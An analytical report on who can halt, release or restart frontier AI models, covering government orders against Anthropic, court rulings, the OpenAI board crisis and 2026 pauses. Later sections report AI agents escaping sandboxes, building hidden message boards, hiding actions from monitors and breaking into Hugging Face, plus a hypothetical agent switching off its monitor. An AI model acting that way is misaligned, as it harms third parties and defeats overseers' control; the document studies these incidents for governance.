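In the paper's model, *β* is the advantage of taking work that others refuse, *γ* is the prestige gained from restraint, and *κ* is the cost of restraint. An institution does best by choosing a restraint level of *r* = (*γ* − *βr̄*)/(2*κ*), where *r̄* is the average level. If all institutions behave alike, each chooses *γ*/(2*κ* + *β*). With the paper's default values of 0.8 for *β*, 0.3 for *γ* and 0.6 for *κ*, that level is only 0.15.

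The model explains why voluntary promises may be weak. It does not show that a veto would work, because it assumes that a veto raises restraint to whatever level the rules demand. A university with a veto could still lose contracts to one without.

Sahoo and colleagues expect resistance from institutions and warn that hostile actors could capture the committees. They also acknowledge that a veto would not change who funds the research. Another objection is that elected governments, not researchers, are responsible for national defence. Supporters could reply that refusing to supply a project does not prevent a government from pursuing it elsewhere, but in that case the veto may only move the work to a less cautious institution.

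A general-purpose model that orders supplies for a hospital could do the same for an army, so a committee would have to control what customers did after the sale. The committee's veto would come too late if the developer had already handed over the model's weights.

### Who holds which power

On paper, authority over frontier AI in the United States is much less divided than in the earlier example, where a regulator and an allied government both had vetoes over N4. A company's leaders can usually release a model, keep it running or stop it, and no AI law requires them to get a public body's consent first. The main risk under these rules is therefore that a single decision-maker will misjudge a warning or have too much to lose by acting on it. Deadlock would become more likely if new laws required a public body to consent to a halt. The two American proposals avoid this by letting a public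 authority order a halt without the company's agreement.

The table is current as of late November 2026. Restart powers are the least clear, because most of the rules do not cover them. The table lists an authority as able to block a restart if it can keep its order in force.

| Law, company or proposal | Who must consent to release | Who can stop a running model | Who can block a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
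| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | The developer alone | The developer, or the Commission within the EU market | The Commission, while its measure is in force |
| South Korea, Article 60 | Not covered | The head of any central agency, if there is imminent danger to people | Not specified |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | Not covered | The developer or provider, or a competent state agency, after a serious incident | Not specified |
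| China, generative AI measures | The provider, with official assessment at filing | The provider, or regulators after serious or uncorrected violations | Regulators, while a suspension is in force |
| US federal and state AI laws | The developer alone | The developer alone | The developer alone |
| OpenAI | Management, and the Safety and Security Committee can refuse | Management; the committee's power is unclear | Unclear, unless a restart counts as a release |
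| Anthropic | Management and the board | Management, or the board through its control of management | Management and the board |
| Google DeepMind | Management, under Alphabet's control | Management, under Alphabet's control | Management, under Alphabet's control |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | No new consent required | The developer, or the Secretary of Homeland Security after a covered incident | Presumably the Secretary, while the order is in force |
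| California's recommendations (proposed) | The developer, subject to state standards and independent testing | The developer, or state officials in an emergency | State officials until the danger passes, unless a court suspends the order |

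## Government orders and court review in the United States

No American law written for AI lets a federal official stop a company from deploying a model. But in 2026 the executive branch used informal pressure, export controls and procurement law to keep one Anthropic model from new customers, force the company to withdraw two others, and bar its products from military work.

### The refusal to widen access to Mythos

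Mythos is an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity skills. Anthropic withheld it from the public because hackers might misuse it, and gave access only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. In late April 2026 the company planned to add about 70 organisations, for a total of about 120. The White House opposed the plan over concerns about security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which cites an unnamed official's comments to Bloomberg.

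An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company was short of capacity, saying in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company and the government were still discussing new partners.

The White House does not appear to have cited a law that entitled it to refuse. The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, doubted that it had legal authority but noted that Anthropic complied anyway. The White House was therefore a veto player in practice. Its refusal was easy to maintain because the status quo, in which the 70 organisations had no access, continued for as long as Anthropic waited.

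Anthropic also had reasons to avoid a confrontation. It was already in court with the Pentagon, and the White House was drafting guidance that would let other agencies buy Anthropic's models despite the Pentagon's objections, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The technology policy analyst Neil Chilson, as summarised by thezvi, thought the refusal did little harm in itself but set a worrying precedent. He argued that informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour well-connected companies. The refusal was also not clearly the cautious choice. If the new organisations, some of them European, would have used Mythos to repair their own software, keeping them out left them exposed for longer.

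### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it.

Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It forbade the company to give access to either model to any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reports that the company may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone that evening and kept its other models available.

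In the earlier example, Northmoor could choose any level of operation between unrestricted and none, but Anthropic had no tool for the level that the Commerce Department had ordered. An order about foreigners therefore became a complete shutdown, and American customers lost access although nobody had asked for that.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, issued the directive. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it was concerned that attackers could do the same. Officials disclosed no specific threat. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort after officials had pleaded with the company for hours. If that is accurate, the government acted alone only after it failed to get Anthropic's cooperation.

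Anthropic obeyed the order but thought it was a mistake. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it complained that the letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt almost all new releases, because nobody yet knows how to make safeguards that users can never bypass. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted a law to set out a transparent procedure based on technical facts.

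The company later tested the reported weakness and found that several less capable models, including some from competitors, could produce the same results, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the safeguards from before and after the suspension and judged both extremely strong.

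If this is right, the suspension was close to a false stop, since Fable 5 gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. But the account of CAISI's verdict comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published its own analysis.

It is also unclear who made the decision. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the order, White House officials had been talking to the company, and Amazon's researchers had found the weakness. CAISI had the most relevant expertise but no authority to restrict a model, so the bureau did not need its agreement.

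### The conditions for a restart

Before the directive, Fable 5 stayed available unless someone stopped it. Afterward, Anthropic needed the Commerce Department's agreement to restore access for foreign users. It could have restored access for Americans without that agreement, but only if it had been able to identify them.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after its withdrawal. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because the government could decide who would use it.

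Anthropic made technical changes and promises in return. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests to the main model. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also rejects harmless requests from programmers more often.

In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 would remain available only to approved American organisations. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing capacity for their research.

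Fortune described the result as a return to the status quo of two weeks before. Customers could use the same models again, but the government had gained influence over how models were released. In April it had no clear legal basis when it opposed giving Mythos to new users. By July Anthropic had agreed that only approved organisations would have Mythos 5. The government's influence came from its power to halt a model, much as the veto-player model predicts when bargaining starts from a shutdown.

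Nineteen days is long for a halt that may have been unnecessary. In the earlier error model, a missed stop did as much harm as 100 days of lost service, and one warning in ten was real. With those figures, letting any one of three bodies order a halt is the best rule only if a false stop lasts less than about four days. Fable 5's users could switch to Anthropic's older models, which reduced the harm. Nobody has published how much of the delay came from building the classifier and how much from negotiation, so a better restart procedure might have saved between a few hours and most of the nineteen days.

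### GPT-5.6 and voluntary agreements

OpenAI faced a milder restriction. The government asked it to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW. Such a limit delays a model's public release without an order that a court could review.

By then OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI all had agreements letting CAISI test their models. Before the Fable 5 suspension, thezvi wrote that these tests had not yet had consequences, but that the government could use the results to oppose a release. Executive Order 14409 also kept its early-access arrangement voluntary.

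A developer can refuse a request more easily than an order, but any developer that had watched the Commerce Department force a competitor's model offline in one evening would think carefully before refusing. OpenAI's case is therefore weak evidence that voluntary agreements can delay a release on their own. Companies may comply because they share the government's concerns, or because they fear what it will do if they refuse.

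### The Pentagon and Anthropic's restrictions

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic arose from the company's power to refuse certain uses of its models. American defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main family of models, since 2024. The terms of use prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic thought that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance that AI would make possible.

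In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February at which Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the company that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department.

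Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop the restrictions on Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would treat Claude as a danger to national security and let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's products. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply it without the restrictions.

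Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. He followed this with formal action on 3 March.

The restrictions resembled a veto because the Pentagon needed Anthropic's consent to change them, but Anthropic had no way to enforce them. The court found that the company had no access to Claude once it was running in a national security system, and could not directly see how the Pentagon used it.

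This matters for stop power as well as military policy. Suppose Anthropic discovered that a model it had supplied to the Pentagon was deceiving its users. The company could halt the copies on servers it controls, but presumably only the Pentagon could switch off the rest, and it might be relying on them in a war.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Challenges to the two designations go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case* tracks the Washington case, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* compares the early rulings.

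| | Challenge under military procurement law | Challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | 26 March: preliminary injunction for Anthropic | 8 April: court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Ruling on the merits | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, two to one |
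| Position in late November | Permanent injunction against the government | Designation in force, request for a rehearing pending |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after taking two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a risk, which Lin considered inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

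The statute in the Washington case is broader and covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic had done so by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, and that it did not matter whether the company's motives were good, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

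If the majority's reading stands, a safety measure could lead to a ban. For example, a developer that found a dangerous tendency in its model might train the model to refuse certain military tasks, and the Pentagon could treat that change as manipulation. Developers with government contracts would therefore have reason to seek the Pentagon's approval before restricting a model, which would make the Pentagon an informal veto player over part of their safety work.

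The same problem could affect cloud suppliers. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), asks whether a supplier that threatened to cut off service over unpaid bills would now count as a supply-chain risk. The question would also arise if a supplier threatened to cut off a model it believed to be out of control.

Anthropic's two results also show how hard it is for a company to reverse a government decision that rests on several laws. As the law firm notes, the government had to win only one case. If Anthropic had an independent 60 per cent chance in each court, its chance of winning both cases would have been 36 per cent. Still, its victory in San Francisco limited the damage. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the ruling in Washington lets the Pentagon remove Claude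 from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

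Such requests usually fail. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of late November, the court had not announced a decision.

### How quickly courts can act

Lin issued her preliminary injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a court. Even at that speed, if Anthropic had challenged the Fable 5 directive on the next working day, Monday 15 June, the ruling would have come on 2 July, the day after Fable 5 returned.

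A full decision takes much longer. Lin took 171 days from the filing of the case, and the D.C. Circuit took 200 even though it had agreed to hear the case quickly. The Pentagon had ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. If that period began in early March, it ended about three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled.

A court can shorten a mistaken halt only if it suspends the order while the case continues. When the D.C. Circuit refused to do this in April, it weighed a limited financial loss to one company against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the court later accepted urgency as an excuse for denying Anthropic an advance hearing, because the war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute.

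A judge might reason the same way about an order to halt an AI model that officials considered dangerous. That would keep a dangerous model off, but it would also leave a mistaken order in place for months. The balance could differ for a product as widely used as Fable 5, because the harm would extend beyond a single company.

These cases are only indirect evidence about pauses, because they concern who may buy Claude, and Claude continued to serve other customers throughout. Anthropic was also asking the courts to remove a restriction, so neither case shows how quickly a judge would order a developer to stop a model that it wanted to keep running. A victory for Anthropic might not have been final either, since officials can sometimes issue a new order with better reasons, as they did after the Hornbeck ruling on offshore drilling.

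### Speed and discretion

The June suspension can be read as proof that one authority can stop a frontier model within hours. The Commerce Department did not need a new law, a judge's permission or Anthropic's agreement. Both models were offline on the evening of the order, at most about three days after their release. If the order had required Anthropic's consent, the models would probably have stayed in service, because the company thought the evidence was weak.

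The ninety minutes cover only the last part of the process. The government has not revealed when it learned of the Amazon report or how long officials debated their response. The speed also depended on Anthropic, which controlled access to the models and chose to obey. If a developer had resisted, officials could have had to approach its cloud suppliers. If a company had already published its model's weights, an order would have come too late to cut off access.

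Critics of the order see the same events as proof that this kind of power is arbitrary. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known use of US export-control authority in this way. The Atlantic Council points out that such controls normally target particular uses, such as developing a weapon, and were poorly suited to withdrawing a service from a whole class of users. Anthropic negotiated its release from the order in private, so other companies cannot tell what would lead to a suspension or how to end one.

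The executive was also inconsistent. The Pentagon treated Anthropic as a threat while the Commerce Department tested its models under a cooperative agreement and the White House looked for ways to buy them. Counting the executive as a single veto player hides these differences. The Pentagon controlled its own purchases and the Commerce Department controlled exports, and each could act against Anthropic without the other.

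The Atlantic Council's analysis proposes several reforms:

- The Commerce Department should publish the criteria for restricting a model, the notice a company will receive and the procedure for an appeal.
- CAISI should review the model's safety, and the Bureau of Industry and Security should act only if CAISI makes a written finding.
- Before suspending a widely used model, the government should have to find broad, continuing harm and send its finding to congressional committees within 48 hours.
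- Emergency orders should expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence.

Neither publishing the criteria nor informing Congress afterwards would slow a halt. The other changes involve a trade-off. If the bureau could act only after CAISI agreed, CAISI would become a veto player over the halt. At the earlier error rates, one body acting alone stops 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If two bodies must agree and judge independently, they stop 64 per cent of dangerous models and 1 per cent of safe ones. CAISI's expertise might improve those figures, but waiting for its agreement could delay a decision. The Atlantic Council itself describes CAISI as underfunded and without a confirmed director.

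Requiring evidence of continuing harm would prevent officials from acting on many early warnings. Northmoor's agent, for example, had not yet caused broad harm. An expiry date on halts would also affect bargaining. A developer may prefer to wait for a halt to lapse, because the model can then return without any agreement, unlike when a permission lapses. A 30-day limit would not have shortened the suspension of Fable 5, which lasted 19 days.

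Anthropic has proposed a narrower standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each way of bypassing a model's safeguards by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to discover. With a common scale, officials and companies could debate specific scores. But the companies drafting the standard also sell the models, and the standard would not establish who may order a halt.

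### Misuse and misalignment

The Fable 5 case is limited as evidence mainly because the government was worried about people misusing the model. Nobody claimed that Fable 5 was pursuing its own aims or evading its developer's control. The companies' proposed scale also focuses on misuse, and an agent like N4 that switched off its own monitor would get no score under it.

The difference affects whether an order like the one in June would work. The directive's terms barred foreigners from the models but let Americans keep using them. That makes some sense if the danger is a foreign hacker, but a misaligned model could do harm while working for an American customer, or inside its developer's offices before release. To contain N4, officials would need to restrict what the model could do, whoever was using it.

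A restart would also be harder to justify. Anthropic could build a classifier for a known weakness and measure how often it worked, but Northmoor would have to show that N4 had stopped concealing its actions, which good behaviour in a test would not prove. A halt for misalignment may therefore last far longer than the roughly two weeks that Anthropic and the government spent on Fable 5.

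## Pauses and reversals inside AI companies

The Commerce Department's order took effect within hours because Anthropic obeyed it. When a company decides for itself whether to halt, formal authority usually lies with its board and chief executive. OpenAI's experience shows that formal authority can differ from practical power. In 2023 its directors used a power they clearly held, but the company reversed their decision within five days. In 2026 staff saw signs that agents were misbehaving but left them running, weeks before the company halted much larger projects.

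### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 a non-profit board of six people controlled OpenAI. Investors had a claim on the profits of a subsidiary but could not vote for directors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and supplied most of OpenAI's computing, but it had no seat on the board.

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed Greg Brockman as chair. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

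The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. By Sunday she was trying to bring Altman back, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch. Hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman's return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

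### Power without a vote

The board could dismiss Altman without the consent of the employees, Microsoft or the investors, so they were not formal veto players, but they could make its decision impossible to sustain. On Friday the directors were choosing between OpenAI with Altman and OpenAI without him. By Monday, refusing to reinstate him would have left the company with hardly any staff, and its former employees would have continued the same work at Microsoft.

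Each group's power depended on the others. Employees could threaten to leave because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and the offer mattered because so many of them were willing to accept it. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, but the sale was in doubt without Altman. Many employees therefore had a financial reason to support him, as well as loyalty to him.

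Northmoor's board would face a similar risk if it dismissed the chief executive for refusing to halt N4. Her replacement could order staff to shut down the servers, but they might refuse, or threaten to resign unless the board reinstated her. Northmoor's directors would be in a stronger position than OpenAI's, who gave their staff almost no evidence for what they had done, if they could show employees the protected copy of the log.

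### Disputed reasons for the dismissal

The OpenAI board's decision to remove Sam Altman was not a pause prompted by a misalignment warning. When Emmett Shear became interim CEO, he wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Reuters reported that researchers had sent the directors a letter warning of a powerful discovery shortly before the dismissal, but a source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter.

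The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's removal for OpenAI's new board and concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust between him and the directors, not from concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

Toner gave a different emphasis in a podcast interview that May, saying that Altman had withheld information for years and had several times given the board an inaccurate account of the company's safety processes. She said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever described a 52-page memo in which he had accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying.

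These accounts are partly compatible. The directors may have acted without any particular danger in mind but still believed they could not supervise safety if the chief executive misinformed them. A board in that position has a formal veto over releases but may not know when to use it.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

OpenAI had clearer warnings in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it published a technical report on 26 August with a detailed chronology. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

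In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. Training and testing continued. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity, and responders traced it to agents using an internal software service as a message board during an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

This is the closest real case to the eleven-minute gap in N4's log. The monitoring worked, and staff correctly identified the source within the company. They could have ordered a halt without a regulator's consent or a board vote, but they judged that the evidence did not justify one. A count of veto players would not have predicted this outcome. The outcome fits better with the error models, in which a single reviewer sometimes misses a real danger.

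Late on 4 July the agents' activity overwhelmed the software service. The next day responders took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt it without one known weakness, and the rebuild also erased the message board. Cybersecurity testing resumed on 7 July. A day later the agents were back on the internet and had built another message board.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Yet responders had identified it eight days earlier. Requiring a second person's approval would have made the restart safer only if that person had seen the June findings, because another manager who had read only about the service failure would probably have made the same mistake.

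Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described OpenAI as failing to act on several warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepted part of this criticism, acknowledging that, in hindsight, some early signals should have led to a quicker response.

### Hugging Face stops the intrusion

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected them, closed the route they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. It could do this without knowing who had sent the agents, and when it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it still did not know which model they ran on.

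Hugging Face could stop the agents only on its own systems. From 13 to 19 July, agents turned to OpenAI's internal network and eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster. As Perez warned, stopping agents in one place can let activity continue elsewhere.

Other companies' safeguards also hindered Hugging Face's response to the attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards stopped them from processing the malicious code. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, and within hours finished work that would usually have taken days. Without such an alternative, AI providers with no role in the response could have delayed it.

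On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert about OpenAI's internal systems followed on 19 July. The next day OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI admitted its involvement on 21 July, five days after the original disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police, although its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

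### Nine days to find every copy

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it quickly stopped the ExploitGym runs in progress and, on 20 July, blocked the test from running anywhere in the company. Shutting down the model itself took longer. By 23 July staff reported that they had stopped all work involving the model's family, and on 25 July OpenAI halted all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July staff found another version still in use and shut it down.

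OpenAI took nine days to shut down the last known version after linking its agents to the attack, even though it owned the model, controlled the research environment and needed nobody's permission. It has since begun to build tools that can find and halt tests across the company. Northmoor would need similar tools, because it can halt N4 only where it knows N4 is running.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Decision |
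|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices unauthorised internet access | Training and testing continue |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advise against stopping the run |
| 5 to 7 July | An overloaded software service fails | OpenAI takes it offline, then resumes testing |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face removes them from its systems |
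| 19 to 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack | OpenAI stops and then blocks ExploitGym |
| 23 to 29 July | Staff search for related models | OpenAI shuts them down in stages |
| 7 August | OpenAI finds that a new model, Astra, may have critical hacking abilities | OpenAI adds monitoring and pauses parts of the work |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause | The largest planned run stays on hold |
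| 28 August | New security requirements are in place | OpenAI restarts the largest run |
| 20 September | A research model reaches the internet | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| 28 September | The press reports failed safety tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelves the planned October release |
| 1 October | OpenAI completes further security tests | Training resumes |

### What the August pause covered

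Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described OpenAI as pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. The pause lasted two weeks and applied only to reinforcement learning (a training stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks) for the latest models intended for release.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company had already suspended some internal uses of its frontier models straight after the attack. It suspended research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. The company then reviewed each kind of work separately, and some resumed fairly soon. Smaller training runs continued while the largest was on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart of the largest run to 28 August and says the company was still holding back some smaller experiments.

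OpenAI said it slowed down because of the attack on Hugging Face and evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. Astra was not involved in the attack. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told journalists its new safeguards were not a direct response to the attack, although the attack had made them more urgent. The pause was therefore a response to both a misalignment warning and a capability finding, and OpenAI has not published enough to separate their effects.

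Forlini called it the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development because of safety concerns, but the company had already suspended internal use of another model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how this model worked for long periods and kept looking for ways around restrictions. In one test, it spent an hour finding a flaw in its isolated environment so it could post its results publicly. OpenAI withdrew the model from staff, added monitoring and restored limited access some weeks before July.

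The available accounts do not identify who ordered the August pause. OpenAI's technical report describes teams reporting to executive leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says its response went through this review process but does not say that the group or the committee ordered the pause. Senior management most likely made the decision.

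### A rule for uncertain cases

OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. For the most serious alerts, it also now expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

On 27 June the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it, whereas the new rule would have required them to have a reason to let it continue. Suppose ten of 100 serious alerts are real, and staff reach a correct conclusion within 30 minutes in half of the real cases and half of the false ones. The new rule would halt five dangerous runs that the old approach would have let continue, along with 45 harmless ones. Halting that many harmless runs is acceptable for research tests that staff can restart the same afternoon, but it might not be for a system that hospitals rely on.

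Someone still has to carry out the pause. If three teams receive the same alert, each might expect another to act, as in the volunteer's dilemma. OpenAI is working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds. That would solve this problem, but it wouldn't help when teams disagree about an alert.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI improved those monitors using its investigation of the attack, so their success on the same events is weak evidence that they would catch the next incident. And an earlier alert, on 27 June, had not led anyone to stop the run.

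### How far outsiders could check

Most of this chronology comes from OpenAI. Hugging Face independently confirmed the intrusion and its own response, but it could not see what OpenAI's staff knew in May or June.

METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research provided another check. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. According to Perez's summary, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also stated that, apart from the redactions they had noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

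Their inquiry mainly examined the agents' behaviour, not OpenAI's management. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the warning in May, the discovery on 20 July and the August decisions. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning and possibly the last one.

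METR has since argued for independent investigations into what causes such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and into whether the developer's remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. A company that had to wait for the results would pause for much longer than OpenAI's two weeks.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

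The new safeguards did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained it and paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that reinforcement learning and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October.

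During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environment. The agents escaped from isolated machines, moved between systems and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and further restricted network access. It described the new offline environments in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, three weeks after training restarted.

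OpenAI set the conditions for its own restart, judged whether it had met them, and told the public afterwards. It concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

On 22 October METR and Redwood published a separate pilot review from earlier in the year, which had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

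Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The release had been planned for October. On 1 September OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model and praised how well it stayed within scope, but that improvement did not carry over reliably to GPT-6.1 Astra.

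Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, like withholding N5, was a decision about release, so OpenAI did not have to switch anything off. Training restarted on 1 October, but that did not settle whether the company would release the model later.

### Anthropic's partial halt

On 23 July, Anthropic halted its external cybersecurity evaluations, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. Anthropic also paused some higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

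OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic scanned about 141,000 evaluation transcripts and found three incidents, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations. The first dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, so Anthropic's own monitoring had missed the problem for months. An accident at one company can therefore help an independent company find its own problems, even when neither can order the other to stop.

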